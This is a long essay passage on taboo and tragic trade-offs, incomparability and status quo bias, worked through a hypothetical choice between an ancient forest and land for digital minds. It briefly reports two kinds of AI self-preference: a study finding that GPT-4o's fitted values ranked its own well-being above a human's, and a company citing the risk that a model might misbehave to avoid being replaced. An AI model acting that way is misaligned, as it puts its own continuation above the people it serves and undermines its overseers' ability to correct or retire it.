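Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, had people make decisions themselves instead of judging someone else's. Each of 84 students in Zurich faced a taboo choice, a tragic choice and a routine choice between job offers. For the taboo choice, some students imagined running a village after a flood and chose between better flood protection and a facelift for the village square. The others faced a taboo choice about safety at work. On a seven-point scale of difficulty, students rated the taboo choices easiest (2.34 on average), the routine choice harder (2.89) and the tragic choices hardest (5.25). A second experiment, with 130 students, produced the same order (3.11, 3.77 and 4.64). In one of its tragic choices, the head of a company had to choose between paying for safer factories and paying for less pollution.

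Tragic choices also felt worst in both experiments. The taboo ones felt slightly worse than the routine one in the first experiment, but not reliably in the second. Hanselmann and Tanner suggest that a sacred value works as a shortcut because it gives people a single sufficient reason to choose. Sloman's example, in *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, is that people who don't drink never have to ask themselves whether they have had enough.

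I find the result about tragic choices more convincing than the one about taboo choices. The students who read about the flood overwhelmingly preferred flood protection to a prettier village square, and such a one-sided choice would be easy even for someone who held nothing sacred. The first experiment's other taboo scenario, about safety at work, was hardly easier than choosing a job (2.85 against 2.89). A fairer test would offer something much more tempting than a prettier square.

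### How firm "never" is

Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca (1997) call a value protected if people say they would not sacrifice even a little of it for any benefit, however large. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, summarise earlier findings about people who hold forests as a protected value. These people tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. They would refuse to buy shares in a company that destroys forests even if the purchase had no effect on the destruction. They are also less willing than other people to destroy one forest to save several.

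The hardest question for the official was whether she would clear one hectare to stop someone else from clearing two. People with protected values tend to refuse, which suggests that many who seem to rank forests above everything actually believe that nobody may make the trade. Some of them also refuse to destroy a forest for economic gain but would destroy one to prevent a loss, so these people might agree to clear land to keep existing minds running, but not to create new ones.

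Baron and Leshner tested how serious people are when they refuse to trade. In their first experiment, an interviewer read 13 situations to 50 students in Philadelphia, and 58% said that cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest was never acceptable, no matter how great the benefits. When the interviewer then asked for exceptions, 69% of those who had ruled out felling the forest could think of a benefit that might justify it. But across all 13 situations, people withdrew only 10% of their "never" answers. People seem able to imagine an exception without believing they will ever meet one.

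In the second experiment, another 50 people chose from a list of possible excuses for a similar set of acts. Saving a human life made the act acceptable in 30% of cases, and economic benefits did so in only 11%. In 38% of cases, people said they couldn't imagine any situation that would make the act acceptable. In later experiments, people refused absolutely less often when the harm was small or unlikely. They were also willing to choose when two protected values conflicted, although they tended to think such conflicts don't happen in reality.

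These results partly resolve the official's problem in the desert project, where absolute priority required her to give up 200 million lives because of a one-in-a-billion risk of fire. Someone who says that nothing could justify destroying the forest is probably imagining a large and certain loss, and may have no objection to the power line. Accepting that small risk doesn't mean she would sell the whole forest at some price, just as a parent who accepts the small risk of driving her children to school may still refuse to sell them.

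### Changing the description

Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reviews research in which people reject a taboo trade with outrage but often go along with it once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a tactic for each. Talking about "costs and benefits" instead of money and sacred values makes the trade sound routine. Telling people that selling organs is the only way to save lives makes the sale sound tragic and makes them more willing to sell.

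The vague language is less honest than the claim about saving lives because it hides what someone would be giving up. The claim adds information that, if true, gives people a good reason to change their minds. Similarly, in Chang's example, learning that the million dollars would pay for her mother's operation gives a reason to reconsider the trade.

Redescribing a trade doesn't always make it acceptable, though. In one study Caplan describes, about 90% of people opposed markets in organs and in adoptions. They mainly feared that the rich would get the organs and babies and that the poor would sell theirs out of desperation. Tetlock then asked them to suppose that the poor received vouchers, that everyone had a generous minimum income, and that every other method had failed. About 60% were still opposed. Some may not have believed in the vouchers, but many seem to have had an objection beyond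 the reasons they gave.

Non-cash rewards may work better than cash. The Cato Institute reports that between 64% and 77% of people supported a system in which a public agency gives organ donors a non-cash reward, such as a retirement contribution. Support varied with the number of lives people were told the system would save. Commercial language alone can also cause offence. McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012), in *From the Commercial to the Communal*, found that openly commercial marketing by religious and health organisations distresses consumers, who expect such organisations to put communal obligations first.

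How people hear about the options could matter too. Bartels (2008) found that people relied on moral rules when they judged a harmful decision by itself, but gave more weight to the total harm when they judged both choices together. A newspaper that reports only "officials to clear ancient forest" prompts readers to judge the decision by itself.

People who are uncomfortable thinking about money can also lose money as a result. *The price of not putting a price on love*, by McGraw, Davis and colleagues, reports studies of weddings and funerals in which people looked less for cheaper options and were less willing to negotiate. A family that finds it shameful to bargain over a grave might therefore accept less from a developer than it could have got, so a low settlement doesn't show that the grave meant little to them.

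### Offers that make things worse

Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) tested whether a better offer would win over Israelis and Palestinians who considered it unacceptable to compromise over issues such as the West Bank or the return of refugees. According to Scientific American, those who were offered money as part of a deal expressed more outrage and more support for violent opposition. Opposition fell when the deal had the other side give up something it held sacred, such as Palestinians formally recognising Israel or Israelis formally renouncing their claim to the West Bank.

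A later study by Morteza Dehghani and colleagues asked 75 Iranians about two deals to end their country's nuclear programme. In both, the United States would reduce military aid to Israel, and in one it would also pay Iran $40 billion. Participants who had said that Iran shouldn't give up the programme whatever the cost predicted that the deal with the money would get less public support and cause more anger. The study is small, since these participants were split between the two deals. It also asked them how other Iranians would feel. The result is interesting because the programme had no ancient religious meaning. Sloman adds that Iran's leaders had campaigned to make it a sacred value by presenting it as part of the country's right to autonomy.

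This research suggests that doubling the price offered for the burial ground could make the families angrier. Sloman recommends symbolic gestures, including apologies that name the value someone has violated. A developer might apologise for surveying the graves without asking. A full concession like those in the 2007 study would be harder, because a company usually has only money to give up. Digital minds could make one if they held something sacred themselves. However, the evidence comes mostly from hypothetical peace deals in violent conflicts, and people arguing over a planning application may be less easily insulted.

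### A fishery with hidden losers

In *Evaluating Taboo Trade-offs in Ecosystems Services and Human Well-being* (2015), Tim Daw and colleagues looked for taboo trade-offs in the management of a small-scale fishery in Kenya. They combined an ecological simulation of the fishery with discussions among the people who depended on it. Less fishing seemed to benefit both conservation and profit, but it meant losses for poorer people that did not show up in the totals. Those people included women who made a living by trading small, cheap fish. Nobody had treated the trade-off between profits and these women's well-being as a management issue.

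The researchers then gave participants a simple interactive model and stories about possible futures so that they could discuss who would lose under each policy. The study shows how a taboo trade can go unnoticed if planners report only totals. A figure of 200 minds per hectare would likewise leave out the families who would lose their graves. The study didn't measure outrage or test whether the discussion led to better decisions.

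### Exchange rates from language models

Researchers have also put such trades to language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, fitted a numerical value to each outcome, and calculated exchange rates from those values. In the values fitted to GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. These values also placed GPT-4o's own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of some other AI systems above that of some humans.

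Few people would state such rates aloud, but the method requires the model to pick one of two outcomes. A person who answered enough questions of this kind would also produce exchange rates, even if she thought that lives and money were incomparable. The rates therefore don't by themselves show that the model is willing to trade anything for anything else, just as an official's decision to keep the forest doesn't show how many minds she thinks it is worth.

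Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the values language models express in surveys can change considerably with the format of the question. An official who insisted that a chatbot price a hectare would get a number, but it may not be stable. Before taking it seriously, she should ask again in different words and allow the chatbot to decline.

### "For computers" and "for 200 million lives"

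People's reactions to the forest case will probably depend on how it is described. If a company says it is clearing the forest "for computers", most listeners will think of an ordinary good, and the trade will sound taboo. The trade may sound tragic instead if the company says it is clearing the forest "for 200 million lives". People would then find the decision harder, and would think better of an official who took her time over it. This is a prediction, because the studies above involved children, organs, territory and ordinary forests, but no digital minds.

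Reactions would depend heavily on whether listeners believed that the minds had lives. Someone who didn't would hear "200 million lives" as a sales pitch, and might be angrier than if the company had said "computers". The source matters too, because a company that sells compute has an obvious reason to call its customers lives. The distinction between gains and losses also suggests that "to save 200 million minds" would persuade more people than "to create 200 million minds".

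Tetlock's experiment with the administrator could be adapted to test this. Researchers could tell some people that an official is choosing between a forest and computing capacity, and tell others that she is choosing between the same forest and 200 million digital minds, described as having good lives. They would also vary how long she takes to decide. If the prediction is right, a slow decision will make people angrier in the first group and less angry in the second. A third group could hear about 200 million humans instead. The researchers would need to ask everyone afterwards whether they believed the description.

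### What outrage is evidence of

Outrage at a trade doesn't show that the two sides are incomparable. The people who approved of Robert's quick decision presumably thought Johnny's life was worth much more than a million dollars, which is a comparison. If they had thought neither was better, their anger when he chose the money would be harder to explain. Their reaction fits Chang's idea that some goods are emphatically better than others. But Raz can explain it too, because people can decide just as easily by following a rule against selling lives, without comparing the two.

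Tragic trades are a more promising place to look for incomparability, since people do hesitate over them. But people also hesitate when they lack information, when two options are nearly equal, and when they know what to do but dread doing it. A questionnaire that asks how difficult a choice is can't distinguish these causes from incomparability.

A refusal can be rational even when it is made in outrage. Scientific American calls it a "particularly striking irrationality" that adding money makes people less willing to compromise. It would be irrational if only the money changed, but the offer also reveals what the person making it thinks of you. Someone who believes your family's graves are for sale may not keep his other promises about them. Similarly, a man who has to think for a long time before putting a child's life above a hospital budget might decide differently next time, so it makes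 sense to trust him less.

A flat refusal can also be good policy. A family that refuses to discuss selling its graves will mostly avoid the repeated offers it would get if it were known to consider reasonable ones. Baron and Leshner mention a more general argument from utilitarian philosophers for rules without exceptions. Most political terrorists have believed that their cause justified an exception to the rule against killing, and nearly all were wrong, so people do better to follow the rule even when they think they have found an exception.

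These are reasons for having a firm rule, but they don't show that a particular rule is good. Libertarians felt almost none of the outrage other students felt about the same deals, and Iran's leaders could promote a new sacred value within living memory. Sloman describes an experiment by the political scientist Morgan Marietta in which students read either absolutist or consequence-based arguments about issues such as the environment. The absolutist arguments didn't change the students' opinions, but made them more likely to say the issue was too important for ordinary democratic politics. Both people who want to save the forest and people who want to run the minds could use such arguments.

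## Whether the refusal is a hidden preference for humans

Suppose the official decides that the forest and 200 million digital minds are incomparable, and keeps the forest. Chang points out that incomparability is symmetric: if money can't measure the value of friendship, friendship can't measure the value of money either. So an official who says that compute can't measure the forest's value must also say that the forest can't measure the value of compute.

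If the forest and compute can't be compared, that gives no reason to favour the forest. Many people would say that either choice is then permissible. On Chang's stricter view, a justified choice needs a comparison, so keeping the forest is as unjustified as clearing it.

An official who keeps the forest once could be choosing arbitrarily, but a long run of such decisions is harder to explain that way. If she tossed a coin for each of ten offers, the chance of keeping the forest every time would be about one in a thousand. If she always keeps it, she probably has some further reason, and anyone speaking for the digital minds may suspect an unstated preference for humans, perhaps one she hasn't admitted even to herself.

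### How a default can decide

Her further reason may be the ordinary rule of leaving things as they are unless a change would clearly be better. The economist Truman Bewley built this rule into a theory of choice in *Knightian Decision Theory*, written in 1986 and published in 2002. His decision-maker doesn't know which probabilities to use, so she works with a set of them. She prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set, which leaves many pairs unranked. Bewley adds an "inertia assumption" that she keeps what she has unless she prefers the alternative. He has to assume this separately because it doesn't follow from the options being unranked.

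Suppose the official thinks the chance that the minds have welfare is between 1% and 90%, and values the forest as much as 50 million good lives. The 200 million minds are then worth between 2 million and 180 million lives in expectation. Clearing the forest is better on some of her probabilities and worse on others, so she keeps it. But if the land already held the minds and somebody proposed to replace them with an equally good forest, she would keep the minds. Two officials with identical beliefs and values could therefore make opposite choices about similar land, depending on whether the forest or the minds were there first.

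Without the rule, she might swap the forest for 200 million minds, since neither is better, and later swap the minds for a forest 100 square kilometres smaller than the first, for the same reason. She would have lost 100 square kilometres of forest for nothing. In *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Intransitivity of Choice* (2005), the economist Michael Mandler argues that people with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses by sticking to the status quo. If they move only to something they prefer, no series of moves can leave them with something worse than they started with.

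This is a good reason not to keep changing one's mind, but a poor reason to choose the forest in the first place. An official who decided on the first offer by coin toss and then stuck with the result would be just as safe.

The rule's wording treats everyone alike, but humans and wild species already hold all the land on Earth. Digital minds would arrive last and own nothing, so they would lose every unranked case. This isn't quite a preference for humans, since the rule would also protect digital minds if they had come first. But an official who wanted humans to win could adopt the rule without stating that aim.

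### Saying openly that humans come first

A more candid reason for the refusal is that humans come first. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a version of this view in *The Human Prejudice*. People once thought humans were important to the universe because God took a special interest in them. Williams thinks we should give up the idea that anything is important to the universe, and notes that even our location in the galaxy seems "almost extravagantly non-committal".

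Williams argues that if nothing is important from the universe's point of view, then humans don't need that kind of importance for us to put them first, as Grau (2016) explains in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. They matter more to us, and we are the ones making the decisions. A critic might say that we should care about rationality or self-awareness instead of species. Williams replies that we care about those things because we value them, and we value being human too, so the critic's preference has no firmer foundation than ours.

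*Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of critical teaching notes, makes the good objection that someone who judges humans to be no more important than other animals is also judging from a human point of view. Rejecting the universe's point of view therefore can't settle which judgement is right. Loyalty to humans also needs a defence like any other loyalty, since some loyalties are admirable and others are appalling. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, whom Grau criticises at length, adds that the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care.

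Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy. They want anyone tempted to privilege humans to look first at similar positions that people once widely accepted and used to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals.

Williams had an answer to the comparison with racism, but it works less well for digital minds than for animals. Racists usually either discriminate without giving a reason or give a bad one, such as a false claim about intelligence. People who favour humans say openly that they do so because someone is human, and they don't usually look for a further reason. Williams admits that this doesn't prove they are unprejudiced. He also observes that oppressed groups of humans eventually speak for themselves, whereas other animals never will, so the only question about animals is how we should treat them. A digital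 mind, however, could ask the official why its life counts for less, and the answer "you aren't human" would sound much more like the things racists have said.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss several other defences of special treatment for humans. Humans might be entitled to a larger share because they have more power, but that comes close to the claim that might makes right, and it no longer favours humans once digital minds are stronger. Communities might be entitled to favour their own members, as countries do with welfare payments. But a digital mind that works as an administrator or adviser may be more closely tied to us than a human stranger on the other side of the world.

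They also propose a principle about origins, alongside the one about physical material. If two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, how each came into existence doesn't affect its moral status. The official therefore couldn't dismiss a mind for having been manufactured, but she could still doubt that it was conscious. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that the principle about material covers only conscious minds, so someone who thinks consciousness requires biological neurons can accept it and still deny that digital minds have any interests. That denial would rest on a factual belief about consciousness rather than a preference for humans.

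The same post notes that few people think disability benefits discriminate unfairly against those who don't receive them, because disabled people have greater needs. Humans need living ecosystems and digital minds may not, so an official could protect some forests on these grounds without giving human interests any extra weight. But this argument would justify keeping only as much of the biosphere as humans need, and they could probably survive without this particular forest.

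Putting humans first also raises the question of who counts as human. Savulescu imagines discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. He thinks we wouldn't much mind, and concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that we would go on calling them human, because the ordinary idea of a human being has little to do with biology. If he is right, a faithful digital copy of somebody's grandmother may well count as human too. The official would then have to put some digital minds first too.

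### The happier aliens

Williams tested his critics by imagining an invasion by aliens who are wiser and better than we are. The aliens conclude that the world would improve if they removed us, or at least painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams thinks humans could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a people might resist a stronger neighbour that wanted to absorb it. He suspects that anyone who rejects this loyalty would end up helping the aliens.

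Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher best known for *Animal Liberation*, accepts this. In a reply printed in 2009, which Grau quotes, he says we should reject the tribal instinct and join "the side that does what is right". The economist Tyler Cowen put the case to him again in Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023) and said he didn't know any utilitarian who would fight alongside the aliens. Singer replied, "Okay, you've just met one." He assumed the aliens would give human interests full weight and their calculations would be right.

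Cowen then asked what Singer would do if humans and aliens had no common measure of happiness. Singer said he would still try to use overall happiness, but if he couldn't, he "would just not know what to do". He still wouldn't fight for the humans. This is what the symmetry argument predicts. Without a common scale, he has no reason to give the Earth to the aliens, and since he doesn't accept human priority, he has no reason to keep it for humans either.

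Grau suggests that the argument about aliens reflects a deeper disagreement about moral theory. Some people trust moral theory to correct our loyalties, while others think a theory is mistaken if it implies that we should welcome our own removal. Grau takes the second view and doubts that reason will reconcile the two sides. If people see the forest case in these terms, better estimates of yield per hectare may not settle their disagreement.

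### Fairness to groups

In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) tries to defend humanity against replacement without saying that humans matter more. He begins with a case that shows how hard this is, in which ten digital minds, each with a hundred times as much well-being, replace one happy human. Most theories that judge outcomes by well-being call this an improvement. They would also call each further replacement an improvement, until no humans were left.

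Hong's solution is to apply the idea of diminishing returns to whole groups. He adds up the well-being of each group, then applies a function *g* that rises more slowly as its input grows:

Overall good = g(total well-being of digital minds) + g(total well-being of humans)

Suppose digital minds are 1,000 times more efficient than humans at turning resources into well-being. If *g* is the square root, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of resources. If digital minds are 10,000 times more efficient, the human share falls to 0.01%, the same as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. If *g* is a logarithm, humans get half, however efficient the digital minds are. So the theory protects humanity, but the human share depends almost entirely on the choice of *g*, which Hong leaves open.

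His theory can count against humans, so it is not a hidden preference for them. One of his examples compares a reserve that would let 100 polar bears live with 5 units of well-being a year each with a shopping mall that would give 1,000 humans an extra unit each. The mall produces twice as much well-being. But suppose *g* is the square root and the human group already has a million units. The reserve then adds about 22 to the overall good and the mall only 0.5. If the animals of the forest are a group in the same way, they have a strong claim against human farmers as well as server halls.

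The theory could also favour digital minds. The first few, running on a handful of borrowed servers, would have very little total well-being as a group, and so a stronger claim to the next unit of resources than eight billion humans. But Hong thinks there is no reason to create them in the first place. He holds that worlds containing different groups are incomparable, so a world with only humans is neither better nor worse than one with humans and digital minds. This removes the duty to clear the forest for new minds, but the official still needs a further reason to refuse.

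Hong acknowledges that he starts from the judgement that replacing humanity would be wrong and looks for a theory to support it. Philosophers often work this way, and he gives other reasons to care about groups, such as fairness to people who have been oppressed. But the theory needs a way to decide which groups count, and he offers only a rule of thumb. If every design of digital mind were a separate group, the human share could become very small again.

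### Reasons that don't mention humans

The official may say that the refusal doesn't depend on a preference for humans, because the forest is valuable in itself. In *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?* (1973), the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth destroying every living thing he can before he dies. Most people think he does wrong, although no human will suffer from it. Even someone who puts each human before each animal might accept that the biosphere has this kind of value. The notes on Williams suggest that humanity may not be more important than all the other species on the planet combined.

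Singer thinks an ecosystem matters because of the lives in it. When asked about bringing wolves back to national parks, he told Cowen that the wolves once being part of the ecology is not a sufficient reason if they will make other animals suffer more. The official could answer with the last man thought experiment, but that appeals to an intuition Singer doesn't trust.

She might instead say that the forest matters because it is already here. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2012), the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen argues that if something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep that particular thing, even if we could replace it with something somewhat better. Someone who would swap a fine old building for a slightly finer new one cares about the amount of value in the world but doesn't value the building itself. Cohen also allows that people can value a thing because of their own connection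 with it, which fits the burial ground. He accepts that a good enough replacement can outweigh the reason to keep what exists, and he doesn't think we have any reason to preserve injustice merely because it exists.

Cohen didn't discuss compute, but his argument would protect digital minds and their creations as soon as they existed. This gives a company that expects objections to its server halls an awkward incentive to start running the minds before applying for permission.

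Economists have another reason for caution. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when development can't be undone and more information is coming, it can be better to wait even if development looks better on present evidence. Suppose the forest is worth 40 units, and the minds are worth 100 if they have welfare and nothing if they don't, with even odds. Clearing the forest now has an expected value of 50, which is more than the 40 from keeping it forever. But if scientists will settle the question in ten years, the official can wait and clear the forest only if the minds have welfare. Waiting then has an expected value of 70, the average of 100 and 40.

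The example leaves out the good life lost by waiting ten years if the minds do have welfare, which is up to two billion years (200 million minds for ten years at ordinary speed). But running the minds may also be hard to undo, because it might be wrong to switch them off once they exist, and this is another reason to wait. In any case, the argument for waiting no longer applies once the scientists have reported.

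Finally, she may say that the land belongs to someone. Shulman and Bostrom note that many moral theories forbid us to redistribute other people's possessions, even to someone who would benefit more. This protects the families' graves. But digital minds can't own land today, so a rule that respects existing owners has the same effect as human priority until the law changes. This protection may not last, because if digital minds could vote, a large majority of them could rewrite property law.

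### Would she clear it for people?

All these reasons lead to the same refusal, so we can't tell from the refusal alone which one the official holds. Four questions can help separate them, and the simplest is whether she would clear the forest for human farms or hospitals.

People in general plainly would clear such a forest. According to the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations, farmland and pasture cover about 4.8 billion hectares, more than a third of the world's land. Its *Global Forest Resources Assessment 2025* estimates that people cleared 10.9 million hectares of forest a year between 2015 and 2025, down from 17.6 million a year in the 1990s. Even at the lower rate, they clear an area the size of the imagined forest about every five weeks, mostly for farming.

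At the world average of nearly 0.6 hectares of farmland per person, the forest's land would feed about 1.7 million people. An official who would clear it for them but not for 200 million digital minds doesn't necessarily value one human above a hundred digital minds. The 1.7 million people may already exist and be hungry, while the minds don't exist yet, and nobody doubts that hungry people have welfare.

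To make the comparison fair, Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether we would apply the same rule to non-digital minds in similar circumstances. They imagine a machine that turns garden waste into a human baby every few minutes, and think that societies would then limit births, perhaps by making parents put up enough money to support each child. An official who wouldn't clear forests for an endless supply of such babies can also refuse to clear them for an endless supply of digital minds without favouring humans.

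The official can also reply that past clearing was wrong and that past wrongs don't justify new ones. She may have spent her career opposing it. This is a good reply, and the figures can't refute it, because they describe what humanity has done, not what she would do. A sincere critic of human priority may still be reluctant to condemn the past. When Cowen asked Singer whether he wished that humans had never settled the New World, where many more large mammals might otherwise be living, Singer said no and agreed that the question was intractable.

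But the reply is a reason to keep the remaining forests, not all the land humans have already cleared. About two thirds of the world's farmland is pasture. A thousandth of that pasture would cover about 32,000 square kilometres, enough to run 640 million minds at the yield worked out earlier. Some pastures are ancient grasslands full of rare species, and families depend on many of the others, but it would be surprising if no suitable thousandth existed. An official who refuses to give up forest needs another reason to refuse poor pasture as well. If she offers the pasture instead, that is strong evidence that she isn't merely protecting human property.

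### Would she respect a digital "no"?

Suppose a community of digital minds keeps an archive of its earliest members on the old machines that first ran them. A hospital wants the building and offers the community faster hardware elsewhere. The community replies that the archive is not for sale. If the official thinks the families are right to refuse a car in exchange for a grave but the digital community is being sentimental, she is probably favouring humans.

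One legitimate difference is that software can move to new hardware without losing anything, whereas nobody can copy a grave. But people value original manuscripts even when they have perfect scans, so the official shouldn't assume that the digital minds would be content with a copy.

The nearest real case concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025), the AI company Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed, but it did not promise to act on them. Its reasons included the possibility that models have welfare, but also users' attachment to models, researchers' needs and the risk that a model might misbehave to avoid being replaced.

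In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the promise in its published constitution for its Claude models, with an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement, and said it would try to preserve the weights even after the company ceases to exist. The following month it announced that one retired model, Claude Opus 3, would remain available to paying users.

Anthropic's promise shows that people can decide to keep a digital thing without asking what it would sell for. It is weak evidence about the official's case, because storing weights costs very little and takes up almost no land. The decision also belongs to the company, the models have no right to refuse a sale, and preserving weights is more like keeping an archive than keeping somebody alive.

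### What if the computers were there first?

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity and also bad to decrease it, she should explain why the present amount is best. If she can't, we have reason to suspect that she favours it only because it is the present amount.

For the official, the quantity is the area of land used for compute. She opposes increasing it by 10,000 square kilometres. If she also does not want to reduce it by removing some existing server halls and letting the forest return, she should explain why the current area is exactly right.

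She may have a good explanation. Bostrom and Ord accept that the losses and risks involved in change can justify keeping things as they are. A replanted wood wouldn't be an old forest for centuries, so the gain from removing a server hall is smaller than the loss from building one. Removing halls that are running minds might also kill somebody, but we can avoid that complication by asking about finished halls that have never run a mind. Jacob Nebel goes further in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), arguing that a bias toward the status quo can be rational if, as Cohen thinks, we have reason to favour valuable things that already exist. So failing the reversal test doesn't prove that she has made a mistake, though it is a reason to ask more questions.

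An even cleaner version removes the status quo. A retreating glacier uncovers 10,000 square kilometres of bare rock that nobody owns, and soil and a forest will form there if people leave it alone. Someone who relied on existing value or existing rights has no reason to prefer the forest. If the official still insists on it, she must value forests for their own sake or for what they do for humans.

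### Would she accept a large human loss?

The last question is whether she would keep the forest even if doing so seriously harmed humans, for instance if clearing it were the only way to feed those 1.7 million people during a famine. Someone who values the forest chiefly for human benefit would clear it, while someone who thinks the biosphere outranks everything else must let the people starve, which very few people would do.

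It would be unfair to conclude that everyone who refuses to trade the biosphere for compute has a hidden preference for humans. Baron and Leshner's participants accepted saving a life as an excuse more often than economic benefits. They may have been thinking that lives matter more than forests. If so, they should also accept clearing a forest to save 1.7 million existing digital minds that are about to lose their only source of power. Someone who would clear the forest for humans but let the digital minds die, when both have equally good lives ahead of them, would be revealing a preference for humans.

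The table sets out what each reason predicts if the official holds it alone and applies it consistently.

| Her reason for refusing | Would she clear the forest for people? | Would she respect a digital community's refusal to sell? | Would her answer change if computers came first? | Would she accept a large human loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human priority | Yes, for gains she would deny to digital minds | Only if it cost humans little | No, human interests decide either way | No |
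| The biosphere's own value | No, or only for gains that would also justify compute | No prediction | No, she would want a forest there | Yes |
| Fairness to worse-off groups (Hong) | Not if the forest's animals are the worse-off group | Yes, while digital minds are the worse-off group | No, unless it changed how each group was faring | Yes, if humans were still much better off |
| Existing value (Cohen) | Not for a modest gain | Yes, unless a sale would do far more good | Yes, if the computers held something valuable | Yes, up to a point |
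| Irreversibility (Arrow and Fisher) | Not while she could learn more by waiting | Yes, if there was only one copy | Yes, machines are easier to remove than an old forest is to replace | Only while waiting was worth the cost |
| Existing rights | Only if the owners agreed | Yes, if digital minds could own things | Yes, the computers' owners would decide | Yes, if the owners refused |
| Keeping the status quo | Only if it was clearly better | Yes, unless a sale was clearly better | Yes | Yes, unless clearing became clearly better |

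### Refusals that pass

A refusal passes the test for a hidden preference for humans if the official would give the same answer with humans and digital minds swapped. An official who values the biosphere for its own sake passes if she would also refuse the farmers, or if she would yield to farmers and digital minds at the same threshold. An official who follows Cohen passes if she protects the digital archive as firmly as the graves. A refusal based on irreversibility passes, but it justifies only a delay. A refusal based on rights passes only if the official would let digital minds own land.

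The status quo rule is harder to judge. It gives the same answer when the two sides swap places, so using it doesn't by itself show that the official favours humans. But it makes the outcome depend on who arrived first, which could never have been digital minds. If she has no other reason for refusing, she should at least offer them land that humans have cleared and hardly use.

Most real refusals will have more than one reason behind them. Someone might keep the burial ground because it belongs to the families, the oldest part of the forest for its own sake, and the rest because she thinks humans matter more. The first two reasons could be acceptable even if the third isn't.

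Human priority fails a test of impartiality by design, because it recommends treating humans differently. It is still easier to defend when stated openly. An official who states it can answer the comparison with racism, say whether a digital copy of a human counts, and support a compromise. Shulman and Bostrom think that preserving some human privileges could be defensible as a compromise, even if the best moral theory doesn't recommend it. They compare it with the common view that we may protect minorities who are expensive to support. Their examples include the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

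An official who openly prefers humans also has to say how strongly. If she says a human life counts ten times as much as an equally good digital one, the 200 million minds still count as much as 20 million people. For them to count only as much as 1,000 people, she would have to say that one human counts as much as 200,000 digital minds. If creating happy minds is good at all, a moderate preference for humans probably won't save the forest. An official who calls the two sides incomparable never has to name a number, so she can act on an enormous preference for humans while believing she has none.

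## How to choose without a common scale

An official who has no common scale still has to decide what happens to the land. She can often do so without pricing the forest if she takes the questions in this order:

1. Look for an option that avoids the trade.
2. Drop any option that is worse than another on at least one count and better on none.
3. Apply fixed limits, such as a rule that nobody may disturb the graves without the families' consent.
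4. Only then ask how many minds would make up for whatever is still at stake.

The exchange rate comes last because people disagree about it most, and the earlier steps may replace it with an easier question.

### Could the minds run in orbit?

Putting the computers in space would spare both the forest and the degraded land. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites, authorised Elon Musk's company SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites carrying computers. Google and Blue Origin have similar projects, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre satellites*. The hardware in orbit so far is only for testing. The startup Starcloud ran an advanced processor on a satellite in late 2025, and Google did the same in October 2026.

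In theory, SpaceX's Starmind constellation would generate about enough power to replace the forest site. Each satellite's solar panels would generate up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. A million satellites would generate 250 gigawatts at peak, compared with 200 gigawatts from the cleared forest. At one kilowatt per mind, 250 gigawatts is enough for 250 million minds.

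The attraction of orbit is nearly constant sunlight. Musk says a solar panel is five times as effective there as on the ground. In February 2026 he predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months, and that within five years SpaceX would launch more AI capacity every year than the total on Earth. He said this would take about 10,000 rocket launches a year. SpaceX's annual record, set in 2025, is 165 (Ma, 2026, *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*).

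Others are less confident. The Straits Times' report lists radiation, extreme temperatures and collisions with debris as unsolved problems, and Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026) notes that nobody has yet demonstrated the energy and cost benefits at this scale. Deutsche Bank thinks the obstacles are more a matter of engineering than of physics, which is encouraging but gives no indication of what overcoming them would cost. According to Mathur's *Data centres in space?*, Amazon's satellite unit suggested that the launches could take centuries. Amazon competes with SpaceX, so its estimate deserves about as much suspicion as Musk's.

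A Reuters report carried by Head Topics, *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center Satellites* (2026), gives a better reason for doubt. Only about 17,000 satellites exist now, and operators sometimes ask permission for more than they plan to launch. SpaceX once sought approval for 42,000 Starlink satellites and has just over 11,000 in orbit. If a Starmind satellite lasted five years, keeping a million running would require launching 200,000 a year.

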